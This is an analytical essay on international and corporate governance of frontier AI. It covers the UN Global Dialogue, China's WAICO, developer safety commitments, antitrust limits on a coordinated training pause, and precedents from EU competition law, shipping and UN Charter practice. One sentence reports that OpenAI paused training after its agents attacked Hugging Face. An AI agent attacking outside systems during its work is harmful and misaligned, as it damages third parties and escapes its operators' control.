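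The Co-Chairs of the first Global Dialogue wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". The Center on International Cooperation, which quotes them, says the UN's advantage is that it brings all countries together on formally equal terms. The Co-Chairs' claim is about where governments should discuss AI. They did not ask for a power to approve pacts, and their claim leaves small groups free to act.

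Many developing countries want to take part in writing AI rules from the start rather than negotiate their way into them later. Tony Oweke, now a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (2026), he attributes their preference for the UN largely to their experience with rules in other areas. They are now pursuing a UN tax convention because they consider the division of taxing rights under an OECD deal unfair, and a borrowers' platform because creditors shaped the system for handling debt. Changing such arrangements after they were made has been painful.

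A delegation needs someone who understands the subject to have a real say. According to the UN Innovation Network, the Co-Chairs' summary says that gaps in computing power, skills and institutions affect which countries can *govern* AI as well as which can build it. CADE notes the same emphasis on the ability to shape the technology over mere access to it. A rich group that wanted its pact to look legitimate could pay for training and travel so that poorer governments could examine it properly. This would probably help them more than a formal vote on a text they had no time to read.

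### The United States

The United States has opposed global oversight of AI since at least September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel by a vote of 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

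The United States does cooperate with other countries on AI. It belongs to the network of AI testing institutes, has signed the Council of Europe's convention and has agreed to the incident channel with China. But it prefers arrangements that it can leave and whose members it chooses. Kratsios defended this preference by appealing to the independence and sovereignty of nations, which he contrasted with bureaucratic management.

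There is a democratic argument for this view. American voters can remove a president whose AI policy they dislike, but not a UN committee. A majority in the General Assembly might also include many governments that never face a free election. But American voters can speak only for themselves. People in Nairobi or Jakarta use American models and may suffer from their failures, yet have no say over who regulates those models. Washington's chip rules also reach Chinese companies that rent computing power in third countries. A government whose rules affect people abroad owes them some explanation of those rules, even if it rejects the UN as the place to give it.

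### A coalition of democracies

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a middle course between a universal body and a free choice of partners. According to Ryan, who writes for the Toda Peace Institute, governments would require independent tests of the most powerful models at home and could block those with unacceptable risks. Internationally, a coalition of democracies would coordinate regulation, share chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. Amodei hoped for universal participation only in the longer term.

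The coalition's members could claim some legitimacy from their own elections. In 2004, Buchanan and Keohane similarly suggested that a coalition of democratic states might authorise the preventive use of military force if the Security Council failed to act, provided that those states answered afterwards to an impartial body for their decision. A coalition that controlled AI chips without any such review would be asking outsiders to trust it much more.

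Ryan thinks the proposal fails on both verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need access to the places where the danger is, including rivals' laboratories, and a coalition of friendly countries doesn't have that access. He also thinks people expected to follow the rules should have some part in writing them. He notes that the essay mentions developing countries only once, as possible recipients of benefits the coalition might choose to distribute. He adds that democracies weaken their own standing when they exclude others from making rules.

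Ryan prefers the example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspectors, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. The treaty has nearly universal membership, but it let five states keep nuclear weapons and denied them to the rest, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Ryan's case is stronger on inspections, since broad participation allowed them in countries that a group of allies could never have entered.

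Ryan concedes that verification may be very difficult. In 2001, after a decade of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons. He takes this as a reason to start designing AI inspections early, and proposes doing so through a General Assembly process. He also wants a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition to have the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems, with the UN working alongside regional organisations and independent assessors. He leaves open how the body's members would vote, which would determine whether one hostile government could block everyone else.

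A supporter of Amodei's plan could argue that democracies have to begin with partners they trust, especially when sharing technology that a rival could use against them. That is a reasonable argument for limiting who gets chips, but a weaker one for keeping others out of talks on what counts as a dangerous model, because discussing definitions would give away little.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

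China, by contrast, has founded an organisation that any state may join. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, building on an AI governance initiative that China had announced in 2023. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Guterres attended, and in a speech the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and asked for a seat for every nation.

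The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, with its headquarters in Shanghai. A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and it can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. The fullest outside account is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards.

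Neither account gives the Council's voting rule, and SESEC reports that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. Under consensus, any member could block a decision, whether China or Lesotho. Under majority voting, the other members could in principle outvote China, the host country, though they might never do so.

WAICO's three declared priorities are to help developing countries build AI skills and institutions, to match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and to support the UN, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact. Russia's foreign ministry said that WAICO should treat the UN as the central place for global discussion of AI and assist the negotiations there, according to the Russian news site Rambler (2026). These are statements of intent, and nothing in the published summaries obliges WAICO to submit its decisions to the UN or wait for a reply,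 so the two are at most loosely coordinated.

#### Who joined and who did not

Eight more states joined soon after the ceremony. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC lists 37 members and counts 16 of them as Asian, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Malaysia. Another 13 are African, including South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Algeria. Five are in Latin America and the Caribbean, the largest of which is Brazil, and three are in Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry was giving the number of founding members as 38, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026).

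SESEC's list does not include the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Japan, South Korea or any EU member. It also leaves out several large developing countries, including Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Bangladesh. Without the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is, WAICO could not restrain frontier AI development, and its priorities do not suggest that it intends to.

WAICO's 37 members have about 3.3 billion people, roughly 40 percent of the world's population, and more than two in five of those people live in China. The members represent far more people than the G7's do. A Chinese estimate quoted by SESEC puts WAICO members' share of the world's land and population at nearly half, which is somewhat high for population.

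Some WAICO members also belong to other groups. Kenya is in the network of AI testing institutes, and Brazil and Senegal are in the OECD's partnership on AI. For them, WAICO is probably an additional source of training and technology, and joining it does not necessarily mean siding with China. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), from the registry for German internet addresses, nevertheless calls WAICO a "counterweight". SESEC compares it with the Belt and Road Initiative and asks whether its open structure will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards.

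The question about standards concerns outsiders most. The Russian government's list of WAICO's main functions, reported by Interfax (2026), includes bringing technical standards closer together, making systems work with one another and encouraging open-source development. If 38 countries adopted the same safety test for models, companies elsewhere would have to pass it to sell there, even though their governments had no part in writing it. The EU already has this kind of influence over foreign companies.

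The organisation is still being set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said that China was the first to do so. Klerk (2026), a Russian business site, reported that Russia's government accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November. China is also the depositary, so a new member completes its entry by writing to Beijing.

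### Whether an open door is enough

WAICO meets the usual definition of a global body because any state may join, though only about one state in five has signed. If a rule required small groups to report to "a global body", China and Russia might make a pact, present it to WAICO's Council and say that the world had considered it. Any such rule should therefore name the forum.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What an outside state can do | Results by early December 2026 |
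|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Two governments | Ask either government about it | An agreement to talk, with no published rules |
| Network of AI testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Read the published guidance | Joint tests and one set of guidance |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | Join, or ask the Council for observer status | A signed agreement that members are still ratifying |
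| UN Global Dialogue | Every UN member, with companies, researchers and campaigners | Nothing further, since all states have a seat | One session and a summary |

Open membership answers one complaint, because a state that could have joined and chose not to has less reason to protest its exclusion. Joining is also a form of consent, and a coalition of democracies would not offer that option to most of the world.

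The right to join does not include a right to help write the rules. The founders of an organisation settle its purposes, headquarters and voting system, and later members must accept these to join. They may do so because they would lose too much by staying out. If WAICO's members got cheaper AI services or easier loans, a poor government's decision to join might show only that it wanted those benefits.

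The tax dispute that Oweke mentions shows what can happen after a small group opens its agreement to others. In 2015 the OECD and G20 countries finished a package of measures against corporate tax avoidance. The following year they opened the work to other jurisdictions on an equal footing, provided that newcomers committed to the package's minimum standards. About 140 jurisdictions had joined by 2021, when all but four of them (Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka) accepted a new deal on taxing multinational companies. Despite this broad participation, in November 2023 a UN committee voted 125 to 48 to begin work on a separate tax convention. African governments led the effort, and most wealthy countries opposed it. Many of the 125 had been part of the OECD process for years and still felt that others had set its terms.

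WAICO's founders could avoid some of that resentment. They could review the agreement after a few years, give later members an equal vote on changes, and pay for small delegations to attend. They could also publish draft standards and take comments from countries that don't want to join. Under the current agreement, a non-member state needs the Council's permission even to observe the Council's work.

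## Safety agreements among AI developers

WAICO's members are governments, but most of the people who decide whether to train a dangerous model work for companies. Several of those companies have made safety commitments alongside one another, and in September 2026 some of their leaders began discussing slowing down together.

Companies cannot make treaties. In 1952 the International Court of Justice held that an oil concession between Iran and a British company was only a contract, so the rules on registering treaties and notifying treaty partners do not apply to an agreement among AI developers. A company is subject to the law of every country where it does business, and a government can order it to keep a promise or forbid it to make one. Its directors owe duties to shareholders, who may object if it holds back its best product while a rival sells a competing one.

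Competition law is the biggest difference between agreements among states and agreements among developers. Oil-exporting states that agree to pump less break no general rule of international law, but executives who made the same agreement for their companies could go to prison in the United States. Competition authorities, chiefly the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the United States and the European Commission in the EU, can investigate a developer pact and try to stop it, which no global body can do.

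### What developers have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included the leading American laboratories and Zhipu AI of China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to say which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below its thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite its framework. By late 2025, METR had counted published policies of this kind from 12 of the 20 companies.

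Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to misuse them and new capabilities that cause concern. Each member decides for itself how to respond to a danger it learns of this way.

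According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of the leading laboratories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 as individuals. They asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics replied that the signatories were asking Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. This is partly fair, but a laboratory that stopped alone would mostly lose its lead to the others.

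On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each laboratory would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which he committed Anthropic to doing. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists what laboratories might limit under the second step, including the computation they use for training and their use of AI to improve AI. Laboratories might also agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer continued.

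Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and matched the commitment on evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, though he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as another supporter. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded without endorsing the plan, arguing that companies already have a strong reason to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product. None of them signed an agreement to slow down.

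Two weeks later, on 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House accord with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They did not choose a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the accord cannot be enforced in court. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan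 Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they promise | If someone breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies, a few of them Chinese | To publish a framework and hold back a model whose risks they cannot control | Public criticism |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Six American companies at signing | To share information about flaws, threats and capabilities | Unknown, since the terms are private |
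| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Over 1,100 employees, as individuals | Nothing; they ask the government to act | Does not arise |
| Amodei's first step, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | To admit outside evaluators | Public criticism |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies and the US president | Four layers of control, and regular meetings on standards | No legal penalty |

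No company in the table has promised to stop if another company stops, but individual laboratories have paused or delayed training on their own. OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a November post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

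*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says evaluators have also started work at Anthropic. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits both companies with letting evaluators in but thinks they have less access than employees because the companies are protecting their intellectual property. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile article in The American Conservative, says Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that size may make it hard for an evaluator to report bad news.

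### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 US competition law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering any justification, and an agreement among rivals to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could put a coordinated pause in that category.

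Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that the society's ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy work. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided to favour competition.

Felstead analyzes a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone has found a fix. If each developer decides on its own whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to stop carries the most risk. A middle option is for each developer to sign separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and call the pauses. This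 is easier to defend than a formal contract among developers, though one developer's failed test would still keep another's product off the market. Verification and penalties for cheating would make any pause more effective, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Other lawyers are less worried. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law protects restraints that are a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories created their legal problem by what they said, and that they could have announced joint work on safety protocols, which would have slowed releases as a side effect. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a French report, describes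 both views. No court has ruled on the question. Lawrence's argument seems strongest when the pause is tied to shared tests that the laboratories need time to run, and weak when they have agreed only to a delay.

European law gives the parties more room to justify an agreement. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. An agreement is exempt if it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies cooperating on a worthy goal can still break the law. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler, while cooperating on cleaner diesel engines, had agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. AI laboratories that agreed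 on a common safety standard and then promised not to exceed it would be restricting competition in the same way.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei acknowledged in September that some coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of competition law. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had said that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* suggests that the difference arises because those talks appeared to be about safety cooperation, not slowing down.

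The response in Washington was mostly cold. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, since the two together could protect them from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules behind a waiver. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls the plan a case of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden knowing that the state will also impose it on its competitors. This explains why an incumbent might favour compulsory evaluators better than it explains support for a delay, which gives smaller rivals time to catch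 up.

Several officials said that the law already allowed what was needed. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. He alluded to a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC told companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this precedent concerns threat data and does not settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or on release dates. The two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

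Congress considered a narrow proposal from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. Asianet Newsable reports that someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill. In early November that bill was still stalled in the Senate, where a vote to begin debate had failed in July. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, which contains its own small antitrust exemption, expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it. If it expires, laboratories could begin 2027 with less protection than they had when the debate began.

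At the start of December no exemption had been granted for a slowdown, and even the Banks–Schiff text would not cover one. The older Defense Production Act might, because it lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let rival suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic. Officials have to sponsor the agreement and supervise the meetings, which is close to the mediation Amodei described. However, the administration would have to want the slowdown, and Trump has rejected one.

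The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it is separately investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the investigation concerns possible harm to consumers, not the companies' dealings with one another. The FTC later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency is therefore pressing the laboratories over possible carelessness while its chairman distrusts their request to cooperate on safety.

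### Two systems for filing company agreements

Governments have twice tried asking companies to file their agreements with a regulator on a large scale, and the results were very different.

#### Regulation 17

In 1962 the European Economic Community adopted Regulation 17, its first procedural rules for competition law. Companies whose agreement restricted competition could notify the Commission of it and ask for an exemption, which only the Commission could grant. Notification protected a company from fines for what it later did under the agreement, until the Commission ruled or withdrew the protection. Lawyers therefore advised clients to notify the Commission of almost every agreement.

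By 1967 the Commission had 37,450 cases. At ten decisions a week, its officials would have needed 72 years to decide them all. They began exempting whole categories of agreement by regulation and closed most of the remaining cases with "comfort letters", which told a company that the Commission saw no reason to act but did not bind national courts.

In a case from this period that is close to a safety pact, European washing machine makers agreed to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient models. They notified the agreement in 1997, and more than two years later, in February 2000, the Commission announced that it had exempted them. It found that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills and that the public would gain from less pollution.

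The Commission argued for abolishing the system in a 1999 white paper. In 35 years it had prohibited only nine notified agreements that nobody had complained about. Price-fixing cartels did not notify their agreements, so Commission staff spent their time reading harmless ones. And because only the Commission could grant exemptions, a company facing a case before a national court or authority could slow it down by notifying Brussels. Regulation 1/2003 replaced the system from 1 May 2004. Companies now judge for themselves whether their agreements meet the four conditions, and they must prove it if challenged.

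#### The Shipping Act

Under the U.S. Shipping Act of 1916, ocean carriers that wanted to fix rates or share ships needed a regulator's approval, which could take years. The Shipping Act of 1984 removed the approval requirement, but carriers must still file their agreements with the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), which publishes a notice so that customers can comment. An agreement normally takes effect on the 45th day after filing, and U.S. antitrust law then no longer applies to what the carriers do under it.

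The FMC can reject an incomplete filing or ask for more information, in which case a new 45-day period begins when it receives the answers. To block an agreement on its merits, it must show a federal court that the agreement is likely to reduce competition and so cause an unreasonable loss of service or rise in cost. It has rarely, if ever, done so. It also collects minutes and data from the carriers and can go to court later if an agreement turns out badly.

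Shipping customers have complained that this is too lenient, most loudly when freight rates soared during the pandemic while three alliances carried most container traffic. The US Federal Maritime Commission concluded in 2022 that demand had driven the rates, but it was judging agreements it had let through.

The main lesson is that it matters what happens when a regulator does not act. If the European Commission did nothing, companies stayed in doubt for years, whereas if the FMC does nothing, they may begin. The number of filings also matters. Regulation 17 covered every industry in the Community, but the FMC deals with a few hundred agreements in one industry. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an AI regulator would be unlikely to receive more filings than it could handle. It would have more difficulty with expertise, because the FMC reviews freight rates and sailings,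 which it can count, while a regulator reviewing a pause would also have to judge whether the pause made anyone safer.

### A six-month delay by four laboratories

Suppose four American laboratories that all sell in Europe sign an agreement on 1 January 2027 not to start any training run above 10²⁶ operations for six months, and to use the time to test their existing models together. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, that would start to cover developers at the same threshold.

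Under present American law, the four laboratories need no permission for their pact and could begin immediately, but the Justice Department, the FTC, the states or private plaintiffs could later bring antitrust cases against them. A laboratory outside the pact would probably gain business from it, so the most likely plaintiffs are customers who say that they paid too much for older models or waited too long for better ones. Such losses are hard to prove, but if customers proved $400 million in losses, the court would triple the amount to $1.2 billion, and they could collect all of it from any one of the four. The laboratories could first ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to sue, but the letter would not bind the states or private plaintiffs.

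The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also limits the liability of joint research partners to single damages if they notify the government. It would protect the joint testing but probably not the delay, because it excludes agreements that restrict what the partners may research outside the project.

*Under present EU law*, the laboratories could also begin at once if they judged that they met the four conditions. They would argue that having fewer dangerous models is a benefit, that European users share it, and that the four laboratories still compete on price and on the models they have already trained. Necessity would be the hardest condition to meet. The Commission could ask why joint tests without a delay would not have been enough, and the laboratories would need evidence that testers were falling behind. The washing machine case helps them, although the manufacturers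 in that case agreed to withdraw their worst products, while the laboratories would be holding back their best. If the laboratories lost, each could be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The agreement would also be void and therefore unenforceable, so the other three could not sue a laboratory that broke the pause in March.

Under a 45-day filing rule, which Congress would have to create, laboratories that filed on 1 January would begin the pause on 15 February, with protection from antitrust suits. If the regulator asked for more information and received it on 1 March, the pause would begin on 15 April. Any extension would be a new agreement, so to avoid a gap after a pause that ended on 15 August, the laboratories would need to file by 1 July.

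Unlike in shipping, a laboratory can use the wait to start the runs that the pause would prohibit. Even at a third of its peak speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations within the 45 days. The laboratories could not agree to hold off in the meantime, because that agreement would itself be a pause, and the statute would not yet protect it. The statute could solve this by protecting a standstill from the day of filing and letting the regulator end it quickly.

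*Notification to a global body* would mean that the four laboratories send the text of their agreement to the UN and begin the six-month pause on 1 January. Other governments would learn of the pause, and companies elsewhere might decide to join it. But the Global Dialogue does not meet again until 3 May, when two-thirds of the pause would be over, and its participants could not protect the laboratories from a lawsuit. If the text were published, a plaintiff would not have to prove that the agreement existed. The laboratories' lawyers would probably advise against sending it until they had domestic legal protection.

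| Rule | Earliest start | Who can stop the delay | Protection for the laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law now | 1 January | A court, or the FTC subject to a court's review | None in advance |
| EU law now | 1 January | The Commission, a national authority or a court | None in advance, though the pact is valid if it meets the four conditions |
| 45-day filing | 15 February | A court, if the regulator asks | Immunity from antitrust suits once in effect |
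| Notice to a global body | 1 January | Nobody at the global body | None |

Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop at a stated threshold, those that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, and the requirement would also cover companies that refused to sign an agreement. In June he thought Congress was unlikely to act soon. The midterm elections have since given Democrats majorities in both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. It is still unclear what the new majorities will do about AI.

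### Laboratories in two rival states

If two of the four laboratories were Chinese, the pause would also fall under China's Anti-Monopoly Law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict output or the development of new products, with exceptions for some agreements in the public interest. The pause would then have to comply with three sets of competition rules, and any one authority could stop it.

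A national regulator can block an agreement among foreign companies, as China's did in shipping. In 2013 the three largest container lines, Maersk, MSC and CMA CGM, all European, planned to pool their ships on the main east–west routes. They filed the agreement with the US Federal Maritime Commission in October, and after a request for more information it was free to take effect in the United States the following March. The European Commission decided not to open a case. In June 2014 China's commerce ministry refused its consent, and the companies abandoned the plan everywhere.

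A government can also hinder enforcement by ordering its companies to cooperate. American buyers of vitamin C won a judgment of about $147 million against Chinese exporters for fixing prices and limiting exports. The exporters said that Chinese law had required this, and in 2021 an appeals court dismissed the case because of the conflict between the two countries' laws. If Beijing ordered its two laboratories to observe the pause, they might have a similar defence in an American court. The two American laboratories would have no such defence unless their own government did something similar.

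At that point the arrangement has become mainly an agreement between governments. Each government tells its own companies to stop on the condition that the other does the same, and competition law is mostly no longer an issue. A 1946 agreement between the United States and Britain is a precedent for combining agreements between governments with agreements between companies. It let rival airlines set transatlantic fares together through their trade association, as long as both governments approved the fares. No global body took part, though the UN was about to get an aviation agency.

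A global body could still provide inspectors whom both sides might accept, which neither government can do. Amodei's plan depends on outside evaluators such as METR, an American organisation. A Chinese laboratory is unlikely to give METR the same access as an employee, and no American laboratory would admit evaluators chosen by Beijing. Staff from third countries, working for a body to which both governments belong, would have a better chance. To check this particular pause, they would need to see little more than the records of large computing clusters, since it limits only the size of training runs. Companies could hardly arrange even this by themselves, because sharing technical details with a Chinese rival may breach American export controls, a risk that Holland & Knight lists.

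Requiring the global body's *approval* would help the pact much less. It would add a fourth authority to the three that can already refuse, and the pact would still need consent from the other three. Governments could change that with a treaty in which each promised to exempt from its competition law any pause the global body had cleared. But they would be giving up some control over that law, which neither the United States nor China has shown any wish to do.

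The American and Chinese governments have not backed a slowdown either. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days, and *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance, according to Alberto. The newspaper's reaction was predictable, since the proposal put democracies first and kept chip restrictions on China. Chinese and American companies have nevertheless signed the same text once, in Seoul, though each promised only to set limits for itself.

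## Different rules for different effects on outsiders

A small group's obligations to a global body may depend on how its pact affects outsiders. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to limit only their own models, and few people would argue that the rest of the world should have had a vote on that. Such a group might only need to notify the global body. A group of states that threatened to destroy someone else's data centre could seriously harm outsiders, so it might have to consult them or get permission.

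Requiring approval for every pact would delay harmless and urgent ones, while requiring only notification would let a group announce an attack and then carry it out. A duty that increases with the potential harm to outsiders avoids both problems. It also fits the argument that people deserve a say in decisions that affect them, which is stronger when the harm is greater. The drawback is that someone has to decide how much harm each pact could do.

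### Three articles of the UN Charter

Governments already have a graduated system for peace and security in Chapter VIII of the UN Charter, which gives regional bodies more or less freedom depending on what they do. Under Article 52, they may settle local disputes peacefully as long as they respect the purposes of the UN, and their members must try this before taking a dispute to the Security Council. Under Article 53, they may take no "enforcement action" without the Council's authorisation. In all cases, Article 54 requires them to keep the Council "fully informed" of their work on peace and security, including anything they are still considering.

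The Charter does not define "enforcement action", so how much a group may do without the Security Council's authorisation depends on how lawyers read the term. According to Security Council Report's *The Security Council and Regional Arrangements* (2024), they now generally agree that it means only military action. The EU has imposed sanctions on Myanmar's generals, the Arab League on Syria, and the West African bloc ECOWAS on Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea and Niger. All three groups acted without the Council's authorisation, and other governments mostly accepted this.

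In 1962 the International Court of Justice suggested that the UN force sent to Egypt after the Suez crisis was not an enforcement measure, because the countries concerned had agreed to it. On that reasoning, a regional body needs approval only for force that the target state has not accepted.

Groups have not met the reporting duty well. Security Council Report found that their reports vary in form, leave out some activities and rarely mention plans. If governments seldom give advance notice of peace operations, even though the Charter has required it since 1945, they may be no quicker to give notice of AI pacts.

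### Liberia: action first

At the end of 1989, about a hundred rebels under Charles Taylor invaded Liberia from Côte d'Ivoire. By July 1990, President Samuel Doe held only a small area around his palace in Monrovia, the capital. In *Restoring Peace by Regional Action*, Nolte (1993) records that most observers thought more than 20,000 people had died and over half the population had fled their homes.

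Liberia had tried to bring the war before the UN Security Council around June 1990. Its representative later told the members that these efforts "were not approved", according to the Council's record of a January 1991 meeting. Côte d'Ivoire, which then had a seat on the Council, may have been one obstacle.

Without waiting for the UN Security Council, a committee of leaders from ECOWAS, to which Liberia belonged, set up a force called the Cease-fire Monitoring Group (ECOMOG) at a summit on 6 and 7 August 1990. They informed the Council, and on 25 August between 3,000 and 4,000 soldiers landed in Monrovia. The Council first responded officially on 22 January 1991, 150 days after the landing, when its president issued a statement commending the West African efforts. In *Security Council resolution 788*, adopted in November 1992, the Council praised ECOWAS again and banned arms deliveries to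 Liberia, except to ECOMOG.

Nolte doubted that the Council had approved the intervention in Liberia, though people often cite it as a case of action first and approval later. He preferred to read the January statement as a sign that the Council thought no authorisation was necessary, most plausibly because Liberia's government had invited the force. Newspapers had reported that the UN Secretary-General also advised ECOWAS that it needed no authorisation. Nolte thought the statement was less likely to be a late authorisation, because the Council normally makes it explicit when it authorises force. He also doubted that it was mere political support, because the Council could hardly praise an intervention and later treat it as unlawful.

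In 2014 the lawyer Erika de Wet reached a similar view in *Evolving role of ECOWAS and the SADC in peace operations*. She found that recognised governments had consented to all the West and southern African interventions she examined, so it was too early to speak of a new right to use force without the Council. The consent in Liberia was doubtful, however, because Doe had already lost control of most of the country when he gave it.

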